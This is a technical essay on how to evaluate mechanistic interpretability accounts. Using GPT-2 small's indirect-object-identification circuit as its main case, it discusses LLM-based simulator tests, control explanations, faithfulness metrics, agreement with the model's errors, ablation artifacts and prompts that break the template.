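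The IMDB film reviews are the clearest case. The classifier was wrong on half of the selected reviews, so a simulator that always gave the correct sentiment would match it about half the time. In effect, the simulators judged the sentiment of the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's answers. With prompts B1 and C1, every simulator gave the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time, and across all the prompts the simulators matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews.

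On several other datasets, B1 scored above 70%. To score that high, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matches all the correct outputs. Perhaps the same texts mislead both the simulator and the classifier, or some of the "correct" labels are wrong. In either case, oversampling the classifier's errors doesn't fully remove the simulator's advantage, because the simulator may make the same errors without using the explanation.

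The quality of the explanations made surprisingly little difference to the scores. Two methods had the same mean score of 0.712 on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, although one described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" and the other offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even where the simulator disagreed with it, generally made the scores worse.

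Poché and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the simulators ignored the explanations, since an explanation can be understood and still be redundant. They also tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, on tasks that were probably in the models' training data.

The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured are evidence that simulators do use the explanations. As a control, they replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger, so the simulators must have been using something specific in the text. Their questions included moral dilemmas and whether an employee would quit, which a simulator can't answer just by looking them up in its own knowledge. This may explain much of the difference. In Poché and colleagues' experiments, explanations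 also helped most on the hardest task, distinguishing emotions such as anger and annoyance.

### Hiding the class names

ConSim had already tried to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". A simulator that recognizes a surgeon's biography still has to work out which label means "surgeon", and it can only guess if it has no examples or explanations.

Hiding the class names stops the simulator from answering directly, but it creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues showed this with a control called classes-as-concepts, which explains the output "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon". When the real class names were visible, this explanation scored within 0.2 points of no explanation. When the names were hidden, it revealed what the labels meant, and it scored 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the best real method. Most of the gain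 from a good explanation was therefore available from one that contained nothing about how the classifier works. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because "teeth" reveals "dentist" just as well.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Automated simulators would be more useful if their results matched people's, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) relies on earlier findings that the two are correlated. It trains two models with the same architecture as the explained model to imitate that model's outputs, one with explanations and one without, and uses the difference in their accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations are to people. In Hong and Roth's study, however, the language model agreed with people's yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared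 with about 50% for coin flips.

Explanations improved the accuracy of Hong and Roth's weaker simulator by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15, but people's by only 2. The comparison with people isn't exact, because the simulators' averages cover explanations from three models and the people saw only GPT-4's. Still, an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person. The stronger simulator probably gained less because it could predict more without explanations, so switching to a newer simulator can reduce an account's gain even though the account hasn't changed.

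### What this means for circuits

The ordinary IOI task is close to the worst case, because a simulator that knows English will predict correctly whether its account is good, bad or missing. Poché and colleagues advise oversampling the model's errors, but this is hard to do here because GPT-2 small makes so few on the original sentences. Collecting 100 errors would take roughly 14,000 sentences, and the three-step algorithm would get all 100 wrong because it always picks IO on those templates.

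A better test uses prompts for which the account and common sense lead to different predictions. One example is "When Mary arrived, Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to". An English reader expects "Mary". The algorithm removes "Mary", which occurs twice, and outputs "John". If GPT-2 small gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary", someone who predicted that result probably used the account. If it gives "Mary" the higher probability, the algorithm is wrong about this sentence, though one could fairly object that it was never claimed to apply here.

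Using a language model as the simulator is risky because its own knowledge can hide an account's failures and inflate its successes. The simulator may ignore the account and predict "Mary" because that is the sensible answer. If GPT-2 small also prefers "Mary", the account gets credit for a correct prediction even though it implied a different answer.

Ablations avoid this problem, because knowing English doesn't help anyone guess what happens to the logit difference without head 9.9. But language models may know about the circuit itself. GPT-5 could describe the IOI circuit fairly well, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* showed, so asking such a model to predict ablations "without the account" doesn't give a true baseline. A circuit that nobody has published yet would be a fairer test, as long as the simulator can't look it up. (A model trained to predict the effects of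 interventions on itself needs no written account at all, so its success is no evidence for one.)

### Code that knows nothing else

A program has no common sense to fall back on. The three-step IOI algorithm takes only a few lines of Python:

```
def predict(words, names):
    found = [w for w in words if w in names]
    once = [n for n in found if found.count(n) == 1]
    return once[0] if len(once) == 1 else None
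```

For the thirsty Mary, this returns "John", however odd that seems. It returns `None`, meaning no prediction, unless exactly one name occurs once.

Running the program takes almost no effort, but writing it requires someone to settle what the account leaves open. This program, for example, needs a list of names, because the algorithm begins with "identify all the names" without specifying how. Such additions are outside knowledge, but anyone can inspect them in the code. Predicting the effects of ablations is harder. According to the account, the Negative Name Movers lower a name's logit, but a program needs the size of that reduction to predict the new logit difference.

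Huang and colleagues argue for this kind of precision. One of the neuron explanations they checked was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether that includes question marks. They suggest that a programming language might be better than English for explaining models. In their tests, they used small programs to check explanations about spelling, because the language model they otherwise relied on had no access to individual letters.

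If the program predicts well on difficult prompts, the account, together with whatever the programmer added, contains enough information to make those predictions. This doesn't show that a person could learn to make them by reading the prose.

### Control accounts

When a person or a language model makes the predictions, the experimenter needs other accounts to compare with the real one. Every account should go to the same kind of predictor with the same prompts.

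| Control | What the simulator gets | If the real account does no better |
|---|---|---|
| No account | The task and some of the model's answers | The simulator didn't need the account |
| Answer only | "The model picks the name mentioned once" | The details about heads added nothing |
| Shuffled account | The real text with the heads' jobs swapped | It didn't matter which head does what |
| Another circuit | A similar account of a different behaviour | Any technical text would have helped as much |
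| Outsider's account | An explanation by someone who saw only the model's answers | Looking inside the model added nothing |

The answer-only control is the circuit version of classes-as-concepts, and the outsider's account is modeled on Mayne and colleagues' control. For IOI, the answer-only line will probably do as well as the full account on most ordinary prompts, which is another reason to include ablations.

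The shuffled account needs to make different predictions from the real one. Swapping heads 9.6 and 9.9 changes very little, because both are Name Movers. Swapping 9.9 with 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, reverses a prediction, so the shuffled account implies that ablating 10.7 should lower the logit difference instead of raising it. If the test involves only new sentences, the experimenter should change the steps of the three-step algorithm instead, for example to "remove every name that occurs once", because swapping heads leaves the algorithm unchanged.

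Huang and colleagues' results show why a shuffled control is worth running. They compared real explanations with explanations paired with random neurons, scoring both by F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The real explanations scored 0.56 and the random ones zero. But when they combined 16 neurons and fitted a small classifier to their activations, the real explanations scored 0.73 and the random ones 0.69. Nearly all of the 0.73 came from fitting the classifier, but without the control it would have looked like a better result than 0.56.

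## Does a circuit match the model on fresh prompts from its own template?

A circuit mostly matches the model on fresh prompts when the model answers correctly, but mostly doesn't when the model answers incorrectly. GPT-2 small rarely predicts the wrong name in an IOI sentence, but when it does, the published circuit usually still predicts the right one. Because these errors are so rare, an average over many sentences hides the mismatch.

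Filling the original templates with new names and words gives the weakest kind of held-out data. The test is easy to run, though, because a program can compare the extracted circuit with the full model without anyone having to read the explanation.

### The model's own mistakes

The mistakes are spread unevenly, as the blogger ronakrm found in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*. Researchers label the two name orders ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is ABBA, and swapping the names in the first clause makes it BABA. ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on every sentence that the BABA templates, names, places and objects allow, about 9 million. The model gave the subject a higher logit than the indirect object in 1.348% of them, or about 125,000.

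Many of these failures involve particular pairs of names. When Lisa is the subject and Katie the indirect object, the mean logit difference is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1.19, so the model probably gets close to half of these sentences wrong. The mean is 1.82 when Lisa is the subject and anyone else is the indirect object. The model also does badly when Lisa is paired with Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay. The three-step algorithm doesn't distinguish these names from any others. Two larger models, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, failed on only 0.044% and 0.064% of the sentences, and the same search found no obvious pattern in their failures.

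The object named in the prompt can also affect how often the model fails. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) counted an answer as right only if GPT-2 small's continuation began with the correct name, so a continuation such as "the" counted as a failure. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts about "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. With new random prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" never fell below 75%. These rates aren't comparable with ronakrm's 1.348% because the scoring was stricter. The paper attributes its eight objects to Wang and colleagues, but only one of them, "a drink", is among the eight objects in a widely used version of the IOI dataset.

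### The worst cases among a million pairs

Two papers from July 2024 checked how closely the circuit follows the model on individual prompts. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the sentences on which the two differ most. Their measure was the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to every token t in the vocabulary:

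KL = Σ M(t) × ln( M(t) / C(t) )

M(t) is the model's probability for token t, and C(t) is the circuit's. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the circuit gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the model. If the model puts almost all its probability on one token, the divergence is about −ln C(t) for that token, which is 0.7 if C(t) is one half, 4.6 if it is 1%, and 14.6 if it is about one in two million.

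The IOI circuit looks good on average by this measure. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a divergence of 0.44 and a logit difference of 3.24, compared with the model's 4.11.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used resample ablation, with replacement values from three-name sentences, and ran a million pairs of sentences in each of two versions of the test. In the milder version, both sentences in a pair had the same place and object. The mean divergence was 0.59, and 99% of the pairs were below 2.49, but the largest value was 8.83. In each of the ten bad cases that they print for this version, GPT-2 small prefers the right name and the circuit prefers the subject, usually by a wide margin. The sentences look harmless. In one of them, Jacob gives Stephen a necklace.

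Seven of those ten sentences involve a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when the object is romantic. When they grouped their main set of pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly at the extremes, though some other combinations of object and place did badly too. With only ten sentences, other patterns could also fit. All ten use the phrase "had a lot of fun at", and two involve a basketball.

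In the harsher version, which supplied uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's main results, the three-name sentence could have any place and object. The mean divergence rose to 5.15 and the maximum to 14.64. In the worst pair, which included the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". They defend this version by arguing that none of the functions the written account assigns to the heads depends on the place or the object, so changing those words outside the circuit shouldn't matter much.

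It clearly matters, but the harsher version also tests more than the account claims, because the divergence is measured over the whole vocabulary and the account covers only the choice between two names. The replacement sentence also contributes to some of the divergence, since five of the ten worst pairs share the same one.

Random testing can also bound how common bad cases are, though not how bad the single worst case is. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso take a slightly higher percentile of the sample, such as the 96th, as an upper bound on the true 95th percentile. The bound fails only if an unusually large share of the sample falls below the true value, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of that. For 95% confidence, this bound needs 1,282 independent samples. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a much smaller margin takes 31,236. The million pairs in the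 harsher version came from only 1,000 sentences of each kind, so they count as far fewer than a million independent samples.

Another published circuit in GPT-2 small, the "greater-than" circuit, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. It did much better in the milder version of the test, where its largest divergence was 0.60.

### How the ablation method changes the score

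The other paper from July 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, re-examines the claim that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, which leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including those their account doesn't mention. When the later researchers kept only the connections in the account, the median score was well over 100%, so on most prompts the circuit separated the names more strongly than the model does. They find this worrying because this version of the test best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed.

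Smaller choices also affected the score. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers ablated whole heads. Averaging over more three-name sentences raised the score, and BABA sentences scored higher than ABBA sentences.

The recovery percentage also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. In an invented example with two prompts, the model's logit difference on the first is 4 and the circuit's is 3, so the circuit recovers 75%. On the second, the model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 1.5, so the circuit recovers 300%. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, because both averages are 2.25, while averaging the two percentages gives 187.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives the lower figure on the real data as well.

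A circuit can therefore score 87% on average by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others, without recovering about 87% on a typical prompt. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores that large can arise when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, as it often is for Lisa and Katie.

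The paper concludes that the ablation method partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must also compute that. Mean ablation supplies this information, because the averages come from sentences in which a name should also come next.

Work from 2026 supports several of these points:

- Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five Pythia models, a family of open language models. Keeping all outgoing connections from the chosen components, instead of only the chosen connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.
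- *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI sentence that the model gets right. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fall cleanly into one group for ABBA and another for BABA. A single circuit for both orders may therefore blur two somewhat different ones, which could help explain why the two orders score differently.
- Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show that a faithfulness score can favour the wrong circuit. They swapped parts of the IOI circuit for parts outside it, which gave them many circuits of equal size, and compared these in pairs. Under mean ablation, the score preferred the circuit that agreed less often with the model on held-out prompts in 24.7% of pairs. Under resample ablation it did so in 6.1%.

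Geng and colleagues blame the replacement values, which put the remaining components in a context that never occurs in the intact model. They selected 100 cases in which the score persistently ranked the worse circuit higher, and restoring some of the model's original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of them.

### Counting right and wrong answers separately

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on GPT-2 small's mistakes. They generated 100,000 fresh IOI prompts, with both name orders, and found 884 on which the model preferred the subject. They ran several circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the prompts that the model got right, weighting the results to correct for the sampling. A circuit agrees with the model on an error only if it also picks the subject, so a right answer there counts against it.

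The baseline rule "always answer IO" agrees with the model on 99,116 of the 100,000 prompts (99.1%), matching all of the model's right answers and none of its errors. The table compares this rule with four circuits under mean ablation. The last column follows from the two before it and the number of errors.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Error agreement | Overall agreement |
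|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always IO" | – | – | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Published circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |

Programs found the last three circuits. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three were designed to match the model's full output distribution, including its mistakes, but their circuits still failed to reproduce most of those mistakes.

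Despite its high faithfulness score, the published circuit reproduces only about one in seven of GPT-2 small's errors. It matches the model's choice between the names slightly less often than the rule "always IO" does. Geng and colleagues report 99.00% agreement for the same circuit on 100 held-out prompts, under resample ablation with selected connections. At the usual error rate, 100 prompts contain about one error, so that score is almost no evidence of whether the circuit reproduces errors.

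Error agreement also needs a baseline, because a coin flip between the two names would match half of the model's errors and half of its right answers. Under resample ablation, the published circuit's error agreement rises to 40.6%, but its agreement on right answers falls to 91.2%, so part of the rise may come from the circuit becoming less reliable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that a circuit can compute a very different function from the model and still agree with it on a single prompt.

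### Rare errors, close calls and other tasks

One possible explanation is that the circuit searches used too few examples of errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this on IOI by giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because gaps also appear on tasks where the model often fails. EAP-IG searched for a circuit in Google's Gemma-2 using examples from one set of multiple-choice science questions, and the model got 38.4% of those examples wrong. A circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

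Another explanation is that errors tend to be close calls, which even a small disturbance can flip. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model had given by about the same margin. For the published IOI circuit, close calls explained little of the gap under mean ablation, where the pairing reduced it from 84.3 to 80.1 percentage points, but a good part of it under resample ablation, where it fell from 50.5 to 31.3.

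Matching by margin made more difference on some tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a public set of tests that includes the science questions. A Llama-3.1 circuit with 2% of the connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of right answers overall but only 46.7% of the close calls, which was lower than its 54.9% agreement on errors. For Gemma-2 on an easier set of questions, though, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching at several circuit sizes. The subtraction task gives little evidence about the effect of matching, because only 20 of its 56 errors had a suitable partner.

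The results also vary on Docstring, a task in which a small four-layer transformer predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The model was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts. Under mean ablation, the published circuit matched 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its errors. Under resample ablation, this gap fell from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because agreement on right answers fell to 47.2%. A circuit from EAP-IG matched 65.6% of right answers and 69.4% of errors. Docstring has 14 possible answers, so a circuit is much less likely to match a particular wrong answer by chance than on IOI.

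### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the IOI circuit misses the errors because it leaves out particular heads. They started from the 26 published heads and searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence. They used a gradient estimate to pick promising candidates, then ran the enlarged circuits to measure their effect. The search objective rewarded error agreement, with a penalty for losing more than half a percentage point on right answers and a small penalty for each addition. The search selected 63 additions, which more than tripled the circuit's size.

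This extension was frozen and then tested on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong. Agreement with the model on those errors rose from 14.22% (32 errors) to 75.11% (169). Agreement on the prompts the model got right fell from 99.34% to 98.93%, a loss of 106 prompts.

Two controls make it unlikely that just any enlarged or biased circuit would do as well. Structurally matched random extensions reached between 17.33% and 41.33%, with a median of 29.33%. Adding a constant to the subject's logit in the original circuit, chosen to lose about as many right answers, reached only 20.44%. The improvement also held under resample ablation, where error agreement rose from 40.89% to 60.89% and agreement on right answers also rose. On a further 5,200 prompts, however, the loss of right answers was 0.85 points, more than the search was meant to allow.

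Even the extended circuit agrees with the model less often (98.7%) than "always IO" does (99.1%). Overall agreement is a harsh measure here because it ignores how informative a prediction of the subject is. The model agreed on 32 of the about 202 prompts where the original circuit predicted the subject (16%), and on 169 of the about 445 where the extended circuit did (38%). The model predicts the subject less than 1% of the time, so both circuits carry information about where it fails, and the extended one carries much more.

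Zhang and colleagues used the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced to trace how the additions produce the wrong answers. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small gives "Courtney" a higher probability than "Sara". Restored heads carry information about the bone to the S-Inhibition Heads and change what those heads read at the second "Courtney". The signal that normally steers the Name Movers away from the subject then fails, and they copy "Courtney".

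To test this route, the researchers inserted the changed part of the S-Inhibition signal into the original circuit. That alone made the original circuit give the wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. When they replaced the information from the object word with what the heads would have carried for "snack", the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137. Repeating this with the S-Inhibition outputs held fixed removed 68 of those 107 corrections. So the object word acts largely through S-Inhibition, though the experiments don't show which property of a bone matters.

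Some errors involve another route, through five heads in the first layer. These heads change how the model represents the correct name, which alters the keys that the Name Movers later compare with their queries. The regular Name Movers then retrieve less of the correct name, and the Negative Name Movers suppress it more. Putting the changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The published circuit already included two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, as Duplicate Token Heads, but only at the subject's second mention.

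This tracing supports uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that the object word acts through parts of the model outside the circuit. It does not cover the 56 errors that even the extended circuit missed.

### What follows for the written account

All these studies test the circuit by running it as code. None of them had a person read the written account and make a prediction from it, so the results don't measure how well the account helps a reader. On these templates, the three-step algorithm gives the same answers as "always IO", so its error agreement is zero, even lower than the circuit's.

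The results show that the account describes how GPT-2 small reaches the right name, but should not be taken to explain the model's choice on every IOI sentence. The account leaves out the object word, which decides the answer in some sentences. A reader who relied on it would have no reason to expect a different result when the object is a bone rather than a snack.

Adding 63 heads and positions to the diagram wouldn't fix this. A program can run the extended circuit, but a reader can't tell from the list which sentences will fail. A useful amendment would have to specify the conditions for failure, such as which objects weaken S-Inhibition and for which names. It would also have to predict errors better than ronakrm's list of bad name pairs, which lets a reader anticipate some of GPT-2 small's mistakes without knowing anything about its heads.

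## Do circuit accounts predict behaviour on prompts that break the template?

The IOI account predicts some of GPT-2 small's behaviour on prompts outside the IOI templates, but not precisely. It correctly implies that the model will do worse when the right answer is repeated as well as the wrong one, but not how much worse. The extracted circuit does give a number, but the change it shows is far too small.

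Off-template inputs are prompts for the same task whose structure differs from the templates used to find the circuit. In every original IOI sentence, the right name occurs once and the wrong name twice, so a rule about repetition and a rule about grammar always give the same answer. When a prompt also repeats the right name, which is the indirect object, the two rules no longer give the same answer.

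### A prompt in which both names occur twice

In the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to", the natural continuation is still "Mary", but both names now occur twice. The IOI account's prediction for this prompt depends on which part of the account one reads.

Wang and colleagues state the algorithm in two ways. The three-step version makes no prediction when both names are repeated. The shorter version in their introduction picks the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, so it predicts "Mary".

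Read literally, the descriptions of the heads also imply that the model should favour "Mary". The Duplicate Token and Induction Heads act at the second "John", the S-Inhibition Heads read the signal there, and the Name Movers then avoid "John". None of these steps involves the second "Mary", so the margin should be about as large as usual.

An attention head runs at every position, including those where the circuit diagram doesn't show it. Wang and colleagues ran heads 0.1 and 3.0 on random tokens and found that both attend strongly to an earlier copy of the current token. The same heads should therefore detect that the second "Mary" is a repeat and leave a signal there too. If the S-Inhibition Heads read that signal, they will also steer the Name Movers away from "Mary", and that name's lead will shrink.

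It's not clear from the account whether they read it, but an appendix to the paper gives one clue. Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the keys of the S-Inhibition Heads, which help determine where those heads attend, and found that heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 support the right answer through these paths. They class all three among the heads that detect repeats, although the attention of these three is fuzzier than that of the others. So the S-Inhibition Heads may attend to a repeated name whichever name it is.

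One can at least turn the account into a rough formula. In Wang and colleagues' fit to the S-Inhibition signals, the position signal has a weight of 2.31 and the name signal a weight of 0.99. A signal read from the second "Mary" points to Mary instead of John, so it inverts both. If a share w of the S-Inhibition signal comes from the second "Mary" and the rest from the second "John", then

drop in logit difference ≈ 2 × (2.31 + 0.99) × w = 6.6w

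At w = 0.5 the drop is 3.3, which removes nearly all of the usual lead of about 3.55. The calculation assumes that partial signals add up in proportion, but the fit used only complete substitutions. It also ignores that a second "Mary" might help by giving the Name Movers another place to copy the name from. Still, it shows that the prediction depends on w, which the account doesn't specify.

| Reading of the account | Prediction |
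|---|---|
| Three-step algorithm | None, because it removes both names |
| "Not the subject of the last clause" | Mary |
| Head descriptions, read literally | Mary, by about the usual margin |
| Head descriptions, with repeats detected at every name | A smaller margin, of unknown size |
| Extracted circuit | Whatever logit difference it gives when run |

### What GPT-2 small does

Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to try to make the model fail with sentences of this kind. They added one of five short middle sentences about the indirect object. As a control, they used the same middle sentences about the subject instead.

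| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of IO | Model prefers S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Repeating the indirect object made the wrong preference more than thirty times as common. This counts as a successful prediction because the researchers inferred from the model's reliance on detecting repeats that such sentences should cause errors.

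The control shows that an extra sentence does no harm by itself, but it doesn't rule out an effect of distance. The middle sentence that repeats Mary moves the two mentions of John further apart, and the position signal may depend on that distance. In the control, the extra "John" falls between the other two, so the last mention still has an earlier one close by. Wang and colleagues took the S-Inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2, and the logit difference stayed at 3.57. They didn't report the same test with a longer distance. A middle sentence that names nobody, such as "The weather was good", would separate the effect of distance from the effect of repeating Mary.

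None of the readings beats the baseline at predicting the model's answers on individual prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts with the extra mention of IO, the baseline, "always IO", would match the model on about 766. The rule about the last clause and the literal reading of the heads also predict IO every time, so they would match on the same 766. The three-step algorithm makes no prediction for any of these prompts, and using the baseline's predictions instead gives 766 again.

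The gain is zero in each case, but someone who applies the algorithm strictly learns that it doesn't cover the sentence. Someone who relies on the literal description expects "Mary" by a wide margin and has no warning about the 234 errors. In practice, it is easy to miss that the algorithm gives no answer, because an English speaker will supply "Mary" without noticing that step 2 has removed that name.

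The prediction that the margin shrinks is correct on average, but it doesn't identify which prompts go wrong. It also doesn't require knowledge of the heads. Someone told only that the model "picks the name mentioned once" could have thought of repeating that name too, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found these examples without the circuit.

The heads might still help explain the errors. On these prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads attend to both S2 and the second mention of the indirect object, as the less literal reading suggests. But Wang and colleagues only observed this and didn't trace its effects, because neither their IOI sentences nor their three-name sentences contain the pattern.

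### Running the circuit on repeated names

In 2024, other researchers ran the extracted circuit on two similar sets of prompts, DoubleIO and TripleIO, in which the indirect object occurs two and three times respectively. The table gives the mean logit differences.

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 |
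| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 |

The circuit poorly predicts how the model's logit difference changes across these prompts. From the original prompts to DoubleIO, the model's logit difference falls by 1.37 and the circuit's by 0.40, less than a third as much. On TripleIO, which mentions Mary three times, the model's logit difference is 2.26 lower than on the original prompts, a drop of nearly two thirds, while the circuit's is 0.06 higher.

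The circuit's high scores result from the way the ablation works, an effect known as S2 Hacking. On a DoubleIO prompt it happens as follows:

1. The circuit consists of heads at particular positions. It keeps the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads only at S2, the second mention of the subject.
2. In the full model, these heads also run at the second mention of the indirect object, where they can detect a repeat and leave a signal.
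3. To extract the circuit, the experimenter replaces these heads' outputs with averages everywhere except at S2. The signal at the second "Mary" disappears.
4. At the last token, the S-Inhibition Heads find a repeat signal only at the second "John", and they pass that one on.
5. The Name Movers avoid "John" and copy "Mary", as they would if Mary had appeared only once.

So the circuit does well because it can no longer detect that Mary is repeated. The experimenter has also accidentally given it part of the answer. Keeping a head "at S2" requires someone to mark which name is the subject in every prompt, and on a DoubleIO prompt the model has to work that out. On the original templates the marking adds no information, because S2 is the only place where a name repeats.

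One could check this explanation by leaving the same heads active at every name. If S2 Hacking explains the whole discrepancy, the circuit's lead should fall to about the model's lead. S2 Hacking may also explain why the circuit scores higher on TripleIO than on DoubleIO. Once the repeat signals are gone, extra mentions of Mary may only give the Name Movers more places to copy her name from.

### The same heads, but a different result

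The researchers who tested DoubleIO and TripleIO nevertheless concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The circuits they found for the new prompts had all the same heads as the original. The connections overlapped by 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO, and the differences were additional inputs to the existing heads.

This supports one of the account's predictions, that heads which matter on the original templates also matter on sentences its algorithm doesn't cover. The prediction could easily have been false, since GPT-2 small might have used other heads for these sentences. But overlap measures only which parts belong to a circuit, not how strongly they act or what information they carry. On TripleIO, the overlap in heads is complete, yet the original circuit's logit difference is 2.59 times the model's.

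A ratio above 1 is also an error, because an accurate stand-in for the model would lose as much of its lead as the model does. A circuit can keep solving a task on new prompts and still inaccurately predict how well the model solves it.

### Why the size of the drop varies

A preliminary test from August 2026, which its author posted on an online forum, found a much smaller effect. The author put the extra mention in the name of a park, comparing prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with the same prompts about "Cedar Park". Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.23 on average. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the indirect object fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a change of about one prompt.

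The fall in the logit difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.38 if the 128 pairs were independent, but they share eight templates, so the uncertainty about new templates is larger.

The author also recorded where the heads attended. The Duplicate Token Heads put an average weight of 0.53 to 0.57 on the earlier "Mary" when they reached the "Mary" in "Mary Park", about as much as they do for a repeated subject. The weight was almost zero at "Cedar", so these heads detected the repeat, as the account implies. But the S-Inhibition Heads mostly kept attending to S2, although two shifted noticeably towards the extra "Mary", so detecting a repeated name is apparently not enough to suppress it. The author did no patching, so these attention weights don't establish what caused the small drop.

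The table applies the rough formula to all four sets of prompts. The last column is the share of the S-Inhibition signal that would have to come from the extra mentions to produce the drop, though nobody has measured this share.

| Prompts | Extra mentions of IO | Drop in logit difference | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One, in its own sentence | 2.32 | 35% |
| DoubleIO | One | 1.37 | 21% |
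| TripleIO | Two | 2.26 | 34% |
| Forum test | One, in a place name | 0.23 | 3% |

The grammar of the extra mention could explain much of this range. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, the extra "Mary" is the subject of a sentence just before the final clause, so it resembles S2 in both role and position. In "went to Mary Park", it follows a preposition. GPT-2 small processes text from left to right, so its computation at "Mary" can use "went to" but not "Park", which would show that the name belongs to a place. If the S-Inhibition Heads respond more strongly to repeated names that are subjects, the extra mention would affect them in the first case but have little effect in the second.

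The comparisons differ too. The forum test replaced a single word, while Wang and colleagues compared their prompts with shorter ones, so their drop may be partly due to length or distance. The four sets also use different frames. To find out what matters, someone would have to change the role, position and distance of the extra mention one at a time. The results could supply the account's missing rule for where the S-Inhibition Heads attend, and that rule would then need its own test on new sentences.

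### Different signals into the same head

Counting shared heads also misses differences in the heads' inputs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, which found separate groups of circuits for the ABBA and BABA name orders, examined the inputs to head 9.9, one of the Name Movers. Its method looks for a small set of signals whose removal would stop a head from attending to a particular token. A language model then writes a short description of each signal, based on example texts in which that signal is strong.

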